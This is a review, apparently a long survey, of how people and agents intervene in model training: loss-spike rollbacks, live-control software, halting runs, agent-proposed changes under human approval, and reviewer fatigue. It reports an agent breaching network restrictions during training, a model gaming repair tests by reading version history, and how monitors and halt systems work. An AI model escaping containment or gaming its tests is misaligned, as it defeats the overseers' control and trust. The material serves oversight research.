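For K2-V2, the team rolled back only when a loss spike was wide, because wide spikes sometimes hurt later test scores. *BioMatrix* (2026) supports leaving short spikes alone. The loss of its biology model recovered within a few steps each time, and the validation loss was about the same before and after each prominent spike. But in the chemistry models of *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), the loss did not recover by itself after it spiked.

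In the example, suppose the loss is still above 1.50 twenty steps later. The last checkpoint before the spike is from step 10,000. The operator should first confirm that it loads, since checkpoints can be damaged. In the *Reversible Foundations* run, an error had corrupted the newest checkpoint, and training had to resume from one saved 100 steps earlier. The operator can then start three branches (separate continuations of the run) from step 10,000.

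| Branch | Change | Likely meaning if the spike does not return |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | None | A passing fault or chance caused it |
| Lower rate | Half the learning rate for 500 steps | The updates were too large for the model's current state |
| Skipped data | No training on the batches from steps 10,100 to 10,140 | Those batches set off the spike, though the model may still be unstable |

Without the unchanged replay, the operator could not tell whether lowering the learning rate or skipping data had helped. Even with that replay, one successful branch is weak evidence, because chance can also affect whether the loss spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) compares two runs of a small model that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, and the loss spiked in only one of them.

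The operator can compare the branches at step 11,000 by their loss on the same validation examples. A low loss on the branch with the lower learning rate can be misleading, because smaller updates often reduce the loss quickly even if the model learns more slowly afterward. In the chemistry models, a much lower learning rate prevented spikes but left the loss higher at the end of training. Halving the rate for only 500 steps and then restoring it makes the comparison fairer. If all three branches do equally well, the replay is the best choice because it changes nothing else about the run.

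Skipping data is the least certain remedy. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* tested a rule that skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restored the earlier optimizer state. The rule delayed the spikes but did not prevent them. The study concludes that the spikes come from the model's parameters and the optimizer state, not from any single batch.

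One K2-Horizon loss spike suggests the same. Near step 199,555, the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the team resumed training from step 199,500. Six of the resumed attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within the next few steps. The run got past this point only after the team went back to step 196,000.

New spikes then appeared several hundred steps later. At one point the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times, until the team went back another 500 steps. The instability had probably begun before the newest checkpoints were saved, even though the loss still looked normal. An operator should therefore try an older checkpoint if a spike returns at nearly the same step after two or three attempts.

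### From manual restarts to open logs

The best-known examples are two large language models from 2022. Meta's OPT-175B needed at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures, as Zhang and colleagues note. Its operators also chose checkpoints by hand when the loss diverged, and *COPUS* adds that they lowered the learning rate before restarting. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM had roughly 20 loss spikes. Each time, its operators restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. Both teams returned to an earlier checkpoint and made another change, so a successful restart does not show which of the two helped.

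By 2025, programs had taken over much of this routine work. For K2-Horizon, one program relaunches jobs after hardware failures, and another checks the loss every 30 minutes. If ten steps in a row have a loss above 0.97 and at least one of them exceeds 1.2, the second program returns the run to the last checkpoint before the spike. These thresholds are fixed, so the team has to choose new ones if the normal range of the loss changes.

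The program can also load the same faulty checkpoint repeatedly. In the case above, it did so more than forty times before a person's decision solved the problem. The team deliberately left it this way so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, because people still make the hardest decisions, such as how far back to go.

Sometimes no change to a run's settings fixes loss spikes. Marin, an open project that trains language models, had persistent spikes from about step 70,000 while training a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Marin's working log, the earlier spikes did not alarm the team because the loss recovered quickly and the model was doing better than the team's other models for the computing power used. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the team then tried clipping, limiting the size of updates, skipping steps, rebuilding the optimizer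 state and switching optimizers, but none of these worked.

At step 80,000, Marin's team switched to a slightly different network design that keeps some of the numbers in the model's attention layers within a stable range. According to the team's retrospective, this stabilized the loss, and the run continued to step 192,000. The operators' main contribution was working out that the design was at fault, which a program that only restarts jobs could not have done.

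Better designs may make such rescues less common. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports training a model on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike, and shows the unsmoothed loss curve. But the largest K2-Horizon model needed 40 rollbacks in 450,000 steps, 35 of them after a spike. The K2 Team suspects that keeping the learning rate at its maximum made late spikes more common. K2-V2's learning rate fell during training, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40 percent, while the rate was still high. Only 43 to 67 percent of spikes came that early in the K2-Horizon runs with a constant rate.

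These 40 K2-Horizon rollbacks can't be compared directly with OPT's 35 restarts to judge whether anything has improved. OPT's figure counts restarts after hardware failures, while K2-Horizon's counts only returns to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one.

The K2 Team has published logs from 58 training runs, along with 380 checkpoints, the training data and the code, so outsiders can also see much more of what happened. The logs include branches that the team discarded. For the largest model, 222 of the 376 spikes occurred on those branches, so a loss curve of the finished model would leave out more than half of them. Anyone judging how much intervention a run needed should ask for the discarded branches too. Another team with enough computing power could use the published checkpoints to return to a difficult point and test a different response.

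### Changing a run while it continues

With Interactive Training, the software by Zhang and colleagues, an operator can change run settings without ending the job. A change to the learning rate goes through these steps:

1. The operator enters the new rate on a dashboard, or another program sends it.
2. A control server, which runs alongside the training job, receives the command and puts it in a queue.
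3. After the current gradient step, the training program takes the command from the queue and applies it.
4. The training program sends the next loss and gradient norm back to the server, which displays them on the dashboard.

Each command has a time, an identifier and a status such as "pending," "completed" or "failed," so the operator can see whether it took effect. The server logs all commands. When the operator loads an older checkpoint, the software can start a new branch with its own history and show it next to the old one. Adding these controls takes only a few lines of code in programs that use Trainer, a popular training tool from the company Hugging Face.

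In one of three demonstrations by Zhang and colleagues, an expert trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and adjusted the learning rate during training. The expert lowered the rate when the training loss began to swing up and down. This run ended with a lower validation loss than a comparison run, in which the learning rate started at 0.00001 and fell steadily to zero.

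Another demonstration deliberately began with a learning rate of 0.005, 500 times as high. At every step, OpenAI's language model o4-mini received the history of losses and learning rates and could double the rate, halve it or leave it alone. The model lowered the rate and the run recovered, while a run that stayed at 0.005 did poorly.

The last demonstration used NeuralOS, which imitates a computer by predicting the next screen image from mouse and keyboard input. Its developers had trained it for two months on scripted recordings. Over 14 days, they collected 746 recordings of real people using it online and added them to a training job that was already running. Clicking the Firefox icon had usually left the desktop unchanged, but after this training it usually opened the browser. The model also got better at creating folders.

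These demonstrations show that the software works, but provide little evidence that human intervention generally improves training. The GPT-2 test compared one expert with one fixed schedule, and the expert may simply have found a better schedule. A stricter test would use the command log to apply the expert's learning rates automatically, at the same steps, in new runs with other random seeds. If those runs did just as well, the gain came from the schedule, and an automatic search might have found it too. If they did worse, the expert's reactions to that particular run probably mattered.

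The test with o4-mini involved no human intervention, and its comparison run used a learning rate that Zhang and colleagues chose because it would fail. Starting again at an ordinary learning rate would have solved the problem. In the NeuralOS test, the new data is the obvious explanation for the improvement. Stopping the job, adding the same recordings and restarting might have worked equally well. Zhang and colleagues also support the improvement with selected examples and give no success rate across many tasks.

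A more likely benefit is saving time, especially where a restarted job has to wait in a queue for shared computers. The demonstrations did not measure the time saved. To find out whether the software is worth using, a team could record how long its restarts take and how many a live change would have avoided.

Live changes also make a run harder to repeat, since two experts may react differently to the same chart. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that large runs already depend on manual decisions and that others can replay those decisions from the log.

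### Stopping a run

Operators usually stop a run when the validation loss no longer improves or the budget runs out, and a few extra minutes of training rarely matter. They matter much more when the model can act during training, as in reinforcement learning, where an agent may run code or use a network. Loading an earlier checkpoint restores the model's parameters but does not undo what the agent has done to other systems.

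OpenAI had to stop a training run by hand on September 20, 2026. An agent working on a search task found a gap in the network restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half more hours until someone stopped it.

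OpenAI had announced a stricter rule a month earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff had to pause a run immediately if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. The September run continued for much longer than that after the alert, so the rule and a prompt human response were not enough.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. During the pause, it investigated the cause and added blocks to two independent layers of its network protection, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI Publishes Three-Stage Safety Measures for AI in Development* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). TechSpot reports that OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead.

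OpenAI now has a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. ifeng's *OpenAI Deploys "Control Room"* (2026) describes how a monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, if it finds a serious problem, sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the system that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. Stopping the output can take up to 35 seconds because the system that runs the model stores permissions temporarily and may briefly rely on an old one.

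Control Room cuts off the model's output from outside, so it works whether or not a researcher's code includes a way to stop. The stop command in Interactive Training, by contrast, works only if the training program reads its queue and carries out the command. Control Room also rejects requests if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. A fault can therefore interrupt harmless work but should not leave a dangerous job running.

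The 35 seconds start only after a person or program decides to stop the job. In the September incident, raising the alert took up to 15 minutes, and a person took another three to respond. Even with a working halt system, the agent could have continued for more than 15 minutes if the monitor stopped it automatically, or more than 18 if a person had to decide. Noticing the problem accounts for most of the remaining delay, so faster detection would now help more than a faster halt.

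## Letting AI agents adjust a run under human approval

The program that restarted K2-Horizon after loss spikes followed fixed thresholds, so a person still had to work out how far back to restart it. A language-model agent can take over more of the operator's work, because it can read several measurements together, suggest a cause and choose among many changes. In most of the systems below, the agent can make changes without approval within limits that people set beforehand. In one, a person has to approve each training run.

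### One queue for people and agents

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training 2*, present a successor to the software that lets an operator change a run while it continues. The first version had a fixed list of commands for one training tool. In the new version, the training code declares what may change, and people, scripts and agents all work from the same list. A request goes through four steps:

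1. The developer registers settings and actions. A setting, such as the learning rate, can have upper and lower limits. An action is a command, such as "evaluate" or "save a checkpoint."
2. A person, script or agent submits a request to a shared queue. The request names its source.
3. At the next control point, the training loop takes requests from the queue one at a time, checks them and carries them out.
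4. A journal records whether each request succeeded, alongside the measurements, checkpoints and the agent's plans.

In one run, an agent training BERT to classify film reviews asked for a checkpoint. The request was given an identifier in the queue, and the training loop saved the checkpoint at the next control point and recorded a success. The journal entry for the checkpoint listed its step, 200, and its evaluation loss, 0.2709. Someone who later wants to return to this checkpoint can see who asked for it and how well the model was doing.

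If a request goes beyond a limit, the software uses the nearest permitted value. For example, if the maximum learning rate is 0.01 and the agent requests 0.05, the software sets the rate to 0.01, a value no one requested. A developer may prefer to reject such requests, since an extreme value can be a sign that the agent has misread the run.

Only people can take destructive actions or change the agent's configuration, but the agent can make other changes without approval. Zhang and colleagues warn that high-stakes uses need spending limits, rollback rules, and approval gates, where a request waits for a person's decision.

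They tested the software on five tasks with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The first round of each task ran without the agent. In every later round, the agent planned the settings for a new model, adjusted them during training and wrote down a lesson for the next round.

| Task | What the agent could change | Measure | Without the agent | Best round with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Optimizer settings | Validation loss | 0.354 | 0.220 |
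| Sentiment in mixed texts | Weights of sources and classes, learning rate | F1 score (higher is better) | 0.568 | 0.656 |
| Small language model | 27 learning rates for different parts | Validation loss | 5.346 | 5.055 |
| Small language model with two optimizers | Learning rates, momentum, weight decay | Validation loss | 4.797 | 4.429 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Difficulty and reinforcement learning settings | Accuracy on the hardest puzzles | 3.2% | 23.2% |

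Zhang and colleagues state that these scores "are not controlled comparisons of optimization algorithms." The last column is the best of ten rounds, or seven for the puzzles, and the column before it is from a single round. Ten rounds with randomly chosen settings might also have beaten the first round. The results show that one set of controls can work for very different kinds of training. The language model cost only $36.54 for all 47 rounds.

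### Limiting each change

*AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) gives the agent less freedom. GPT-5.4 reads the measurements, the current settings and the results of its earlier changes, then decides whether to act. A smaller model turns the decision into a structured command, and an ordinary program checks the command against the rules. If the command is invalid, the system tries once more to produce a valid one. If that fails, it changes nothing.

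Each setting has a permitted range and a limit on how far one decision can move it. Suppose the learning rate can range from 0.00001 to 0.01, but one decision can at most halve or double it. Going from 0.001 to 0.0001 then takes four decisions, so a mistaken diagnosis can do only limited damage before new measurements arrive. The checking program enforces these limits but cannot evaluate whether a permitted change is a good idea.

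To test the system, Rao and Advani created bad runs. They trained a small language model on 2,000 stories instead of 20,000, so that it overfitted. They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, once with overly aggressive settings and once with overly cautious ones. The results are averages of three runs.

| Test | Bad run | Bad run with the agent | Healthy run |
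|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, final validation loss | 1.971 | 0.900 | 0.663 |
| Aggressive arm, safe successes | 12.1% | 76.4% | 69.5% |
| Cautious arm, safe successes | 41.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% |

The agent reduced the loss on the stories by 54.3 percent. With the robot arm, it received the same instructions for both faults but lowered the main learning rate in the aggressive runs and raised it in the cautious ones. However, the comparison runs kept settings the researchers had chosen to cause trouble. Rao and Advani acknowledge that stopping early could also have limited the overfitting, and that a purpose-built rule is simpler, cheaper and probably more reliable when the fault is known in advance. They did not test the agent against such a rule.

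In another run, the agent could not see its earlier changes or their results. It made a change at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 when it could see this history, and often made another change before the last one could take effect. The arm succeeded in 65.6 percent of attempts. This is only one run, but it suggests that a waiting period between changes would be useful, whether a person or an agent makes them.

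### Choosing where to resume

In *LLMZERO* (2026), Fang, Zhu and colleagues also let an agent choose the checkpoint when training language models with reinforcement learning. After each stage of training, one agent studies the measurements and charts, writes a diagnosis, and proposes new settings and a checkpoint to continue from. Another agent checks the current run every 15 minutes and stops it if it seems unlikely to beat the best one so far. The runs form a tree, and a search program decides which branch to extend next.

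The table gives test accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B. The practitioner's recipe is a fixed set of settings that the researchers had tuned on other tasks. The general agent is a version of Claude that planned its own experiments.

| Task | Before training | Practitioner's recipe | Random search | General agent | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 16.9 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 40.5 |
| Biomedical questions | 31.6 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 |
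| Music theory | 51.4 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| Mixed science | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

LLMZero also beat a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values. But each test had only 500 questions, so a lead of one or two points over the next-best method could be due to chance. LLMZero used at least 4,159 GPU-hours per task, while the general agent used at most 709 because its language model was expensive to run. LLMZero still scored higher than the general agent on all four tasks when Fang and colleagues counted only its first eight attempts.

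In a test with a smaller model, accuracy fell from 61.5 to 49.5 percent when the agents could see only the reward and not the other measurements. But language models often confuse two measurements with similar names, one for how often training limits an update and the other for how often an answer is cut off. The researchers therefore wrote explanations of 12 measurements for the agents. Writing these explanations is one of the few ways people contribute, since the system goes from proposal to training without human approval.

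During one stage of the mixed science task, the validation score rose slightly while the test score fell, because the model's answers had become much less varied. The agent noticed the loss of variety and changed the settings, and the test score mostly recovered. Someone who saw only the validation score would have had no reason to object to that stage.

### An agent that proposes and people who approve

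In *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), people set up the task, the data and the computers. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyzes each finished version of the model, writes new analysis tools when it needs them and proposes the next change. It drafts each training run, but a person has to approve the launch. It also recommends which versions to keep or drop, and a person confirms the choice.

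A 9-billion-parameter model trained with EvoTrainer solved 38.2 percent of software repair tasks, compared with 33.8 percent when human engineers tuned the training. EvoTrainer also did better in mathematics. Its small leads on programming problems and on software repair with a smaller model were not statistically significant. Each version had only one training run.

One early version appeared to solve 48.8 percent of the repair tasks. When the agent examined the model's commands, it found that the model was looking up the correct repairs in the projects' version history. Without access to that history, the model scored 31.0 percent. A person who saw only the first score would probably have approved this version.

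In another branch, the score rose from 29.7 to 33.3 percent while the average attempt grew from about 36 turns to 76. The agent's filter flagged 194 attempts as degenerate, up from 23, and the team rejected the branch. A person therefore needs to see sample attempts and measures of behavior as well as the score to confirm a version responsibly.

Chen and colleagues estimate what the system would have lost without its detailed diagnostics, evolving tools or library of reusable methods. They do not estimate what it would have lost without human approval, so the results cannot show whether people caught anything the agent missed.

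### Deciding what needs approval

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking dangerous actions first, then automatically allowing low-risk ones and sending everything else to a person. The risk depends on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. For a training run, the rules might look like this:

| Agent's request | Rule | Reason |
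|---|---|---|
| Run an evaluation or save a checkpoint | Allow | It does not change the model |
| Change the learning rate a little | Allow within limits | A rollback can undo it |
| Change the loss, the reward or the data | Ask a person | It changes what the model learns |
| Start an expensive run or adopt a new baseline | Ask a person | It uses up the budget, or later work depends on it |
| Delete checkpoints, or edit the test or the journal | Block | It destroys the evidence |

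Numerical limits are not enough for changes to the reward. In one EvoTrainer experiment, the reward included a seemingly mild incentive to be efficient, a factor that fell from 1 to 0.7 as attempts got longer. Within 150 steps, the model was ending its attempts after a single turn and solving nothing. *ATTUNE* (2026), a system that uses an agent to speed up training, has a separate program that rejects any setting that would change the training objective.

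Deciding when to roll back a change is easier before making it than after. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), the agent has to write down its hypothesis, the mechanism it expects and a numerical sign of failure before each run. For example, an agent could propose halving the learning rate to stop the loss from swinging and commit to returning to the last checkpoint if the validation loss is above 0.95 after 500 steps.

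A rollback rule should also specify what to restore. AI Training Manager restores the model and the optimizer state but keeps the current settings, because the old ones may have caused the problem. LLMZero restores only the model and resets the optimizer, so the run can switch to a different optimizer.

### When approval becomes a formality

If an agent sends 40 requests a day and each takes five minutes to check, reviewing them takes more than three hours. An operator with other work may start approving requests without reading them. The best evidence about this comes from agents that write code or handle files, not from agents that train models.

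*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not what it would do.

Human approval can also become a weaker check over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while the number of comments per review fell by 22 percent. Reviewers who became more lenient also tended to comment less, which suggests they were checking less carefully. The agents' code may also have improved, which would justify more approvals.

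The way a request is presented matters too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 80 people decided whether to approve an agent's actions. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions, and some of these violations looked harmless on their own, such as sending an approved recipient a file that the agent had earlier filled with forbidden data.

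People approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe actions when they saw a short description, 32.5 percent when they saw the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps, and 24.2 percent when they saw the same facts arranged to show the action's overall consequence. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance, but the benefit of showing the history is clear.

Small training changes can add up. If an agent lowers the weight of one data source by 10 percent ten times, the source ends up with about 35 percent of its original weight. Each request may be within the limits, and a reviewer who sees only the last one will not notice the total change. The approval screen should therefore show the original value, the value at the last human review, and the proposed value.

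To find out whether reviewers actually evaluate requests, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long they take to decide and how often they edit or reject requests. It also recommends checking a sample of reviews and planting faulty requests that the system blocks before they take effect. A reviewer who has approved 200 requests in a row, typically within four seconds, including nine of ten planted faults, is providing almost no protection.

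The planted faults are important because a high approval rate may only mean that the agent makes good proposals. Response times can mislead too. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code waited longer. The record should show both when a request arrived and when a reviewer opened it.

Many approvals in a row are a poor reason to give an agent more freedom. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

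### Knowing what changed but not why

A journal has to include failures to be useful. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) compared two ways of recording an agent's experiments. A log that kept only successful trials omitted 43 of 50. This is not a typical rate, because Wong chose one task where every trial failed, but such a log can make an agent look far more reliable than it is. In Wong's own system, a program outside the agent's control writes one permanent record for every trial. Interactive Training 2 also records failed requests, but the summary it passes to the next round lists only successful actions.

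Even a complete journal does not explain why a model changed. In some of Wong's experiments, the agent repeatedly edited the batch size in a file, but the program read the batch size from somewhere else. The journal showed an edit followed by a new score, although the edit could not have affected it.

The agent's explanation may not settle the question either. On the music theory task, LLMZero's agent tightened several settings, and the validation score fell from 70.0 to 67.2 percent. The agent concluded that the settings were too strict and loosened five of them, after which the score rose to 83.0 percent. Fang and colleagues checked the observations in the agent's diagnoses against the measurements and found them all correct. But the stage with looser settings lasted 100 steps, compared with 20 for the stage before it. The longer training could explain much of the gain, as could any one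 of the five changes.

As with a loss spike, finding the cause requires replaying the run unchanged from the same checkpoint. The team would also have to train for the same number of steps with each change alone and with all of them together. For five changes and three random seeds, that is 21 runs in total. A team will rarely do this for a routine adjustment, but it is worth considering before turning the agent's explanation into a rule for future runs. EvoTrainer avoids part of the problem by normally changing one thing at a time.

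## Testing whether people understand the model better

People can take part in training without understanding the model. They can label examples, drag the bars in EluciDebug or correct attributions, and see the model improve, while their idea of how it works stays vague or wrong. Researchers call a person's idea of how a system works a mental model. A good mental model lets the person predict what the system will do.

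### Felt and measured understanding

Asking people whether they understand a model is a poor guide to what they know, though it is the easiest test. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict a simulated AI's decisions using explanations of varying accuracy. Of the people given fully correct explanations, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 37 percent of those given the least accurate explanations, although that group predicted only 52.5 percent of the decisions correctly, when guessing would get 50 percent right.

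To measure understanding, researchers have to set a task that people can get wrong. The table describes four such tasks for a program like EluciDebug that sorts messages into hockey and baseball folders.

| Measure | Example of a task | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Which folder will the program choose for this message? | Whether the person knows the reason |
| Stating the reason | Why will it choose that folder? | Knowledge that people can use but not put into words |
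| Finding a planted fault | Researchers make "Friday" count as strong evidence for hockey. What is wrong with the program? | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant |
| Foreseeing the effect of a correction | If "ice" counts for more, which of these messages will change folder? | Effects on messages outside the list |

People can score well on a prediction test because they know the subject, even if they don't understand the model. Suppose a program sorts messages about two sports by topic and gets 90 percent right. Someone who knows both sports but has never seen the program can predict 90 percent of its choices by always giving the true topic. If the program is wrong on half of the test messages, the same person scores only 50 percent.

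A test with planted faults also needs some programs without faults, to show whether people can tell the two kinds apart. A person who reports faults in nine out of ten faulty programs can barely tell them apart if she also reports faults in eight out of ten sound ones.

Foreseeing the effect of a correction is the skill closest to what people need during training, because it helps them choose what to correct next. The four experiments below measured predictions, stated reasons or success at a task. None of them tested this skill or planted a fault.

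### Seeing and editing together

The EluciDebug experiment gave people explanations and the means to edit them at the same time. Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Forty used the full program, and a control group of 37 used a version that only let them label messages. Everyone began with five messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible.

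The participants then took a written test about new topics, swimming and tennis. They read three short messages and were to assume the program had learned only from these. They then predicted how it would sort 12 other messages and gave a reason for each prediction. A researcher who did not know which group each person belonged to scored each reason out of two points. The predictions did not count toward the score because people could have guessed them.

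Only one thing determined the right folder for each message. It could be an obvious word, a subtle word that had appeared in the three messages but had no clear link to the topic, or the number of messages already in each folder.

| What determined the folder | Maximum score | Labels only | Explanations and editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious words | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Subtle words | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
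| Folder sizes | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The total was 52 percent higher with explanations and editing. Most of the gain came from subtle words, and the other two differences were not statistically significant. Even with a complete explanation, people did not fully understand the model. Most people in both groups gave no correct answer about folder sizes, although EluciDebug showed a bar graph of them with every prediction.

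The test also favored the group with explanations. Its members could see a chart of the new program's important words, while the control group saw only the three messages. Such a chart shows the subtle words that the control group missed. The 52 percent therefore partly measures how well people could read an explanation, and may overstate what they had learned in the previous half hour.

Kulesza and colleagues measured the classifiers with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For the hockey folder, precision is the share of messages in it that are about hockey, and recall is the share of all hockey messages that reached it:

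F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, so a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 give an F1 of 0.62. After 30 minutes, classifiers from the group with explanations had an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the control group. The group with explanations labeled an average of 47 messages, added about 34 words, removed 8, and adjusted the importance of words 18 times. The control group labeled 182 messages.

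However, the control group's classifiers could use only ten words at a time, while the other group's ended up with about 36. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained all the classifiers on every word in the labeled messages, the control group's scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. The control group was never ahead after equal numbers of actions, so its classifiers scored higher because it had supplied almost four times as many labels.

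A team with many messages that are quick to label may therefore get the best classifier by asking only for labels, even if the labelers learn less about how it works. Across the 77 people, those who understood their classifier better tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 77 people also came from two groups that used different tools, so the tools could have improved both understanding and classifier quality without one affecting the other.

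The design cannot show whether people learned from seeing the explanations or from editing them, because the control group could do neither. People could have learned which words mattered by seeing the bars. They could also have learned by dragging a bar and watching the predictions change, which would be an effect of controlling the model. Telling these apart would require at least a third group that could see the bars but not move them.

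### Explanations without editing

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, gave people explanations that they could not edit. The task was to judge from census data, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Thirty-six people recruited online formed three groups of 12:

- The first group only gave labels.
- The second saw the model's prediction and judged whether it was correct.
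- The third also saw a bar chart of the five input features that had contributed most to the prediction.

People in the second and third groups could add comments, but only the labels changed the model. Each person answered 20 questions from a model that had started with two labeled examples, and 20 from one that had already received 200 additional correct labels from a program.

The explanations made no detectable difference to how much the models improved. The newer model's accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points with labels only, 11.7 with predictions and 11.8 with explanations, while the other model's hardly changed in any group. But with 12 people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so a moderate benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed.

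How explanations affected people's own answers depended on how well they knew the task. Seeing an explanation, rather than only the prediction, helped people who had done well during practice. With an explanation, those who had done poorly gave worse labels and agreed with the model more often when it was wrong. Each group had only about six of the 12 people, so this result needs repeating with more people.

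Ghai and colleagues did not test understanding directly. The closest evidence is that participants gave lower ratings to explanations of wrong predictions. They may have noticed faulty reasoning, or they may only have disagreed with the prediction and so disliked its explanation.

One person objected that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000," although the model had predicted less. Most people in the census data earn less than that, so the model started from a low score, which the chart showed as a separate bar labeled "base chance." Folder sizes set the starting score in EluciDebug, and people overlooked those too. A test that covers only words or other input features will therefore make people's understanding look better than it is.

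### When the explanation is partly wrong

Ghai and colleagues used a model simple enough for the chart to show its actual calculation. Attributions for neural networks are estimates, and Baer and colleagues tested how much errors in an explanation matter. They showed people a jagged curve and asked whether the AI would put it in class A or class B. A peak in one short stretch of the curve meant A, and a dip meant B. Random peaks and dips of similar size surrounded that stretch, so people needed a heatmap to find it.

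The researchers assigned the classes by this rule instead of using a real AI, so they knew the correct explanation and could shift the heatmap away from it by an exact amount. Each person made 20 practice predictions and learned the simulated AI's decision after each one, then made 20 test predictions without feedback.

| Overlap between heatmap and deciding stretch | Correct test predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
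|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

During practice, only the group with fully correct heatmaps did reliably better than chance, starting at the seventh prediction. In the test, the group with 85 percent overlap also clearly beat chance, so people may be able to learn from slightly wrong explanations if they have more time. The comparison between these two groups was inconclusive, since the smaller overlap could have lowered accuracy by almost 15 percentage points or not at all.

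Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right. Someone guessing would have less than a 1 percent chance of doing that. Many of the others stayed near chance. Lower overlap mainly reduced the number of people who did well. In the two groups with the worst heatmaps, nobody got more than 15 right.

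Of the 23 people who did well with correct heatmaps, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described a wrong one and 2 gave none. Some may have known more than they could put into words, since the shape of a curve is hard to describe. Conversely, in the group with 85 percent overlap, 9 of the 17 people who described the rule correctly got fewer than 16 predictions right. Researchers who use only one of these measures can therefore misjudge many individuals, even if they rank the groups correctly.

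The experiment shows a risk for explanatory interactive learning. If the attributions highlight the wrong parts of the input, people may learn almost nothing about the model from correcting them, and asking them how well they understand the model may not reveal this. Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment does not show whether a bad explanation is worse than none.

### Control without explanations

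*Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) tried the opposite arrangement, in which people could influence an AI but received no explanation of it. Twenty-two pairs played a game in which an AI moved a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. They played for 30 minutes, including pauses to talk. One player could move and resize two circles that affected the cart, while the other could see the gates the cart had to pass and gave directions. Nobody told them what the circles did or how to win. The circles could override the AI's moves but did not retrain it.

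Fourteen pairs averaged more than one gate in a row before the pole fell or the cart left the screen, and the best pair averaged 11. Boulard and colleagues conclude that 20 of the 22 players with the circles gained an understanding they could use. But this figure rests mainly on players' reports of feeling that they affected the cart, so it is closer to felt than measured understanding.

Players often described the circles inaccurately. Several called them magnets or forces that push the cart away, but the circles attract it. As the cart moves toward a circle, the pole tips the other way, and the AI moves the cart back under the pole, away from the circle. The players' explanation still predicts this movement correctly, so it was good enough for this game, but it would mislead someone who had to repair the AI or work out what the cart would do without a pole.

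Good scores do not prove understanding either. One pair passed 12 gates in a row on its first attempt without touching the circles, whose starting position happened to suit the AI. After the players began moving the circles, they passed no more than one gate in a row until their last attempt, when they passed three. For the best pair, the circles overrode the AI in fewer than 5 percent of steps. These players may have learned when to leave the AI alone, which is a useful kind of understanding. But the study had no comparison group that left the circles in place, so it cannot show how much of any pair's score came from the players.

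### How far the results generalize

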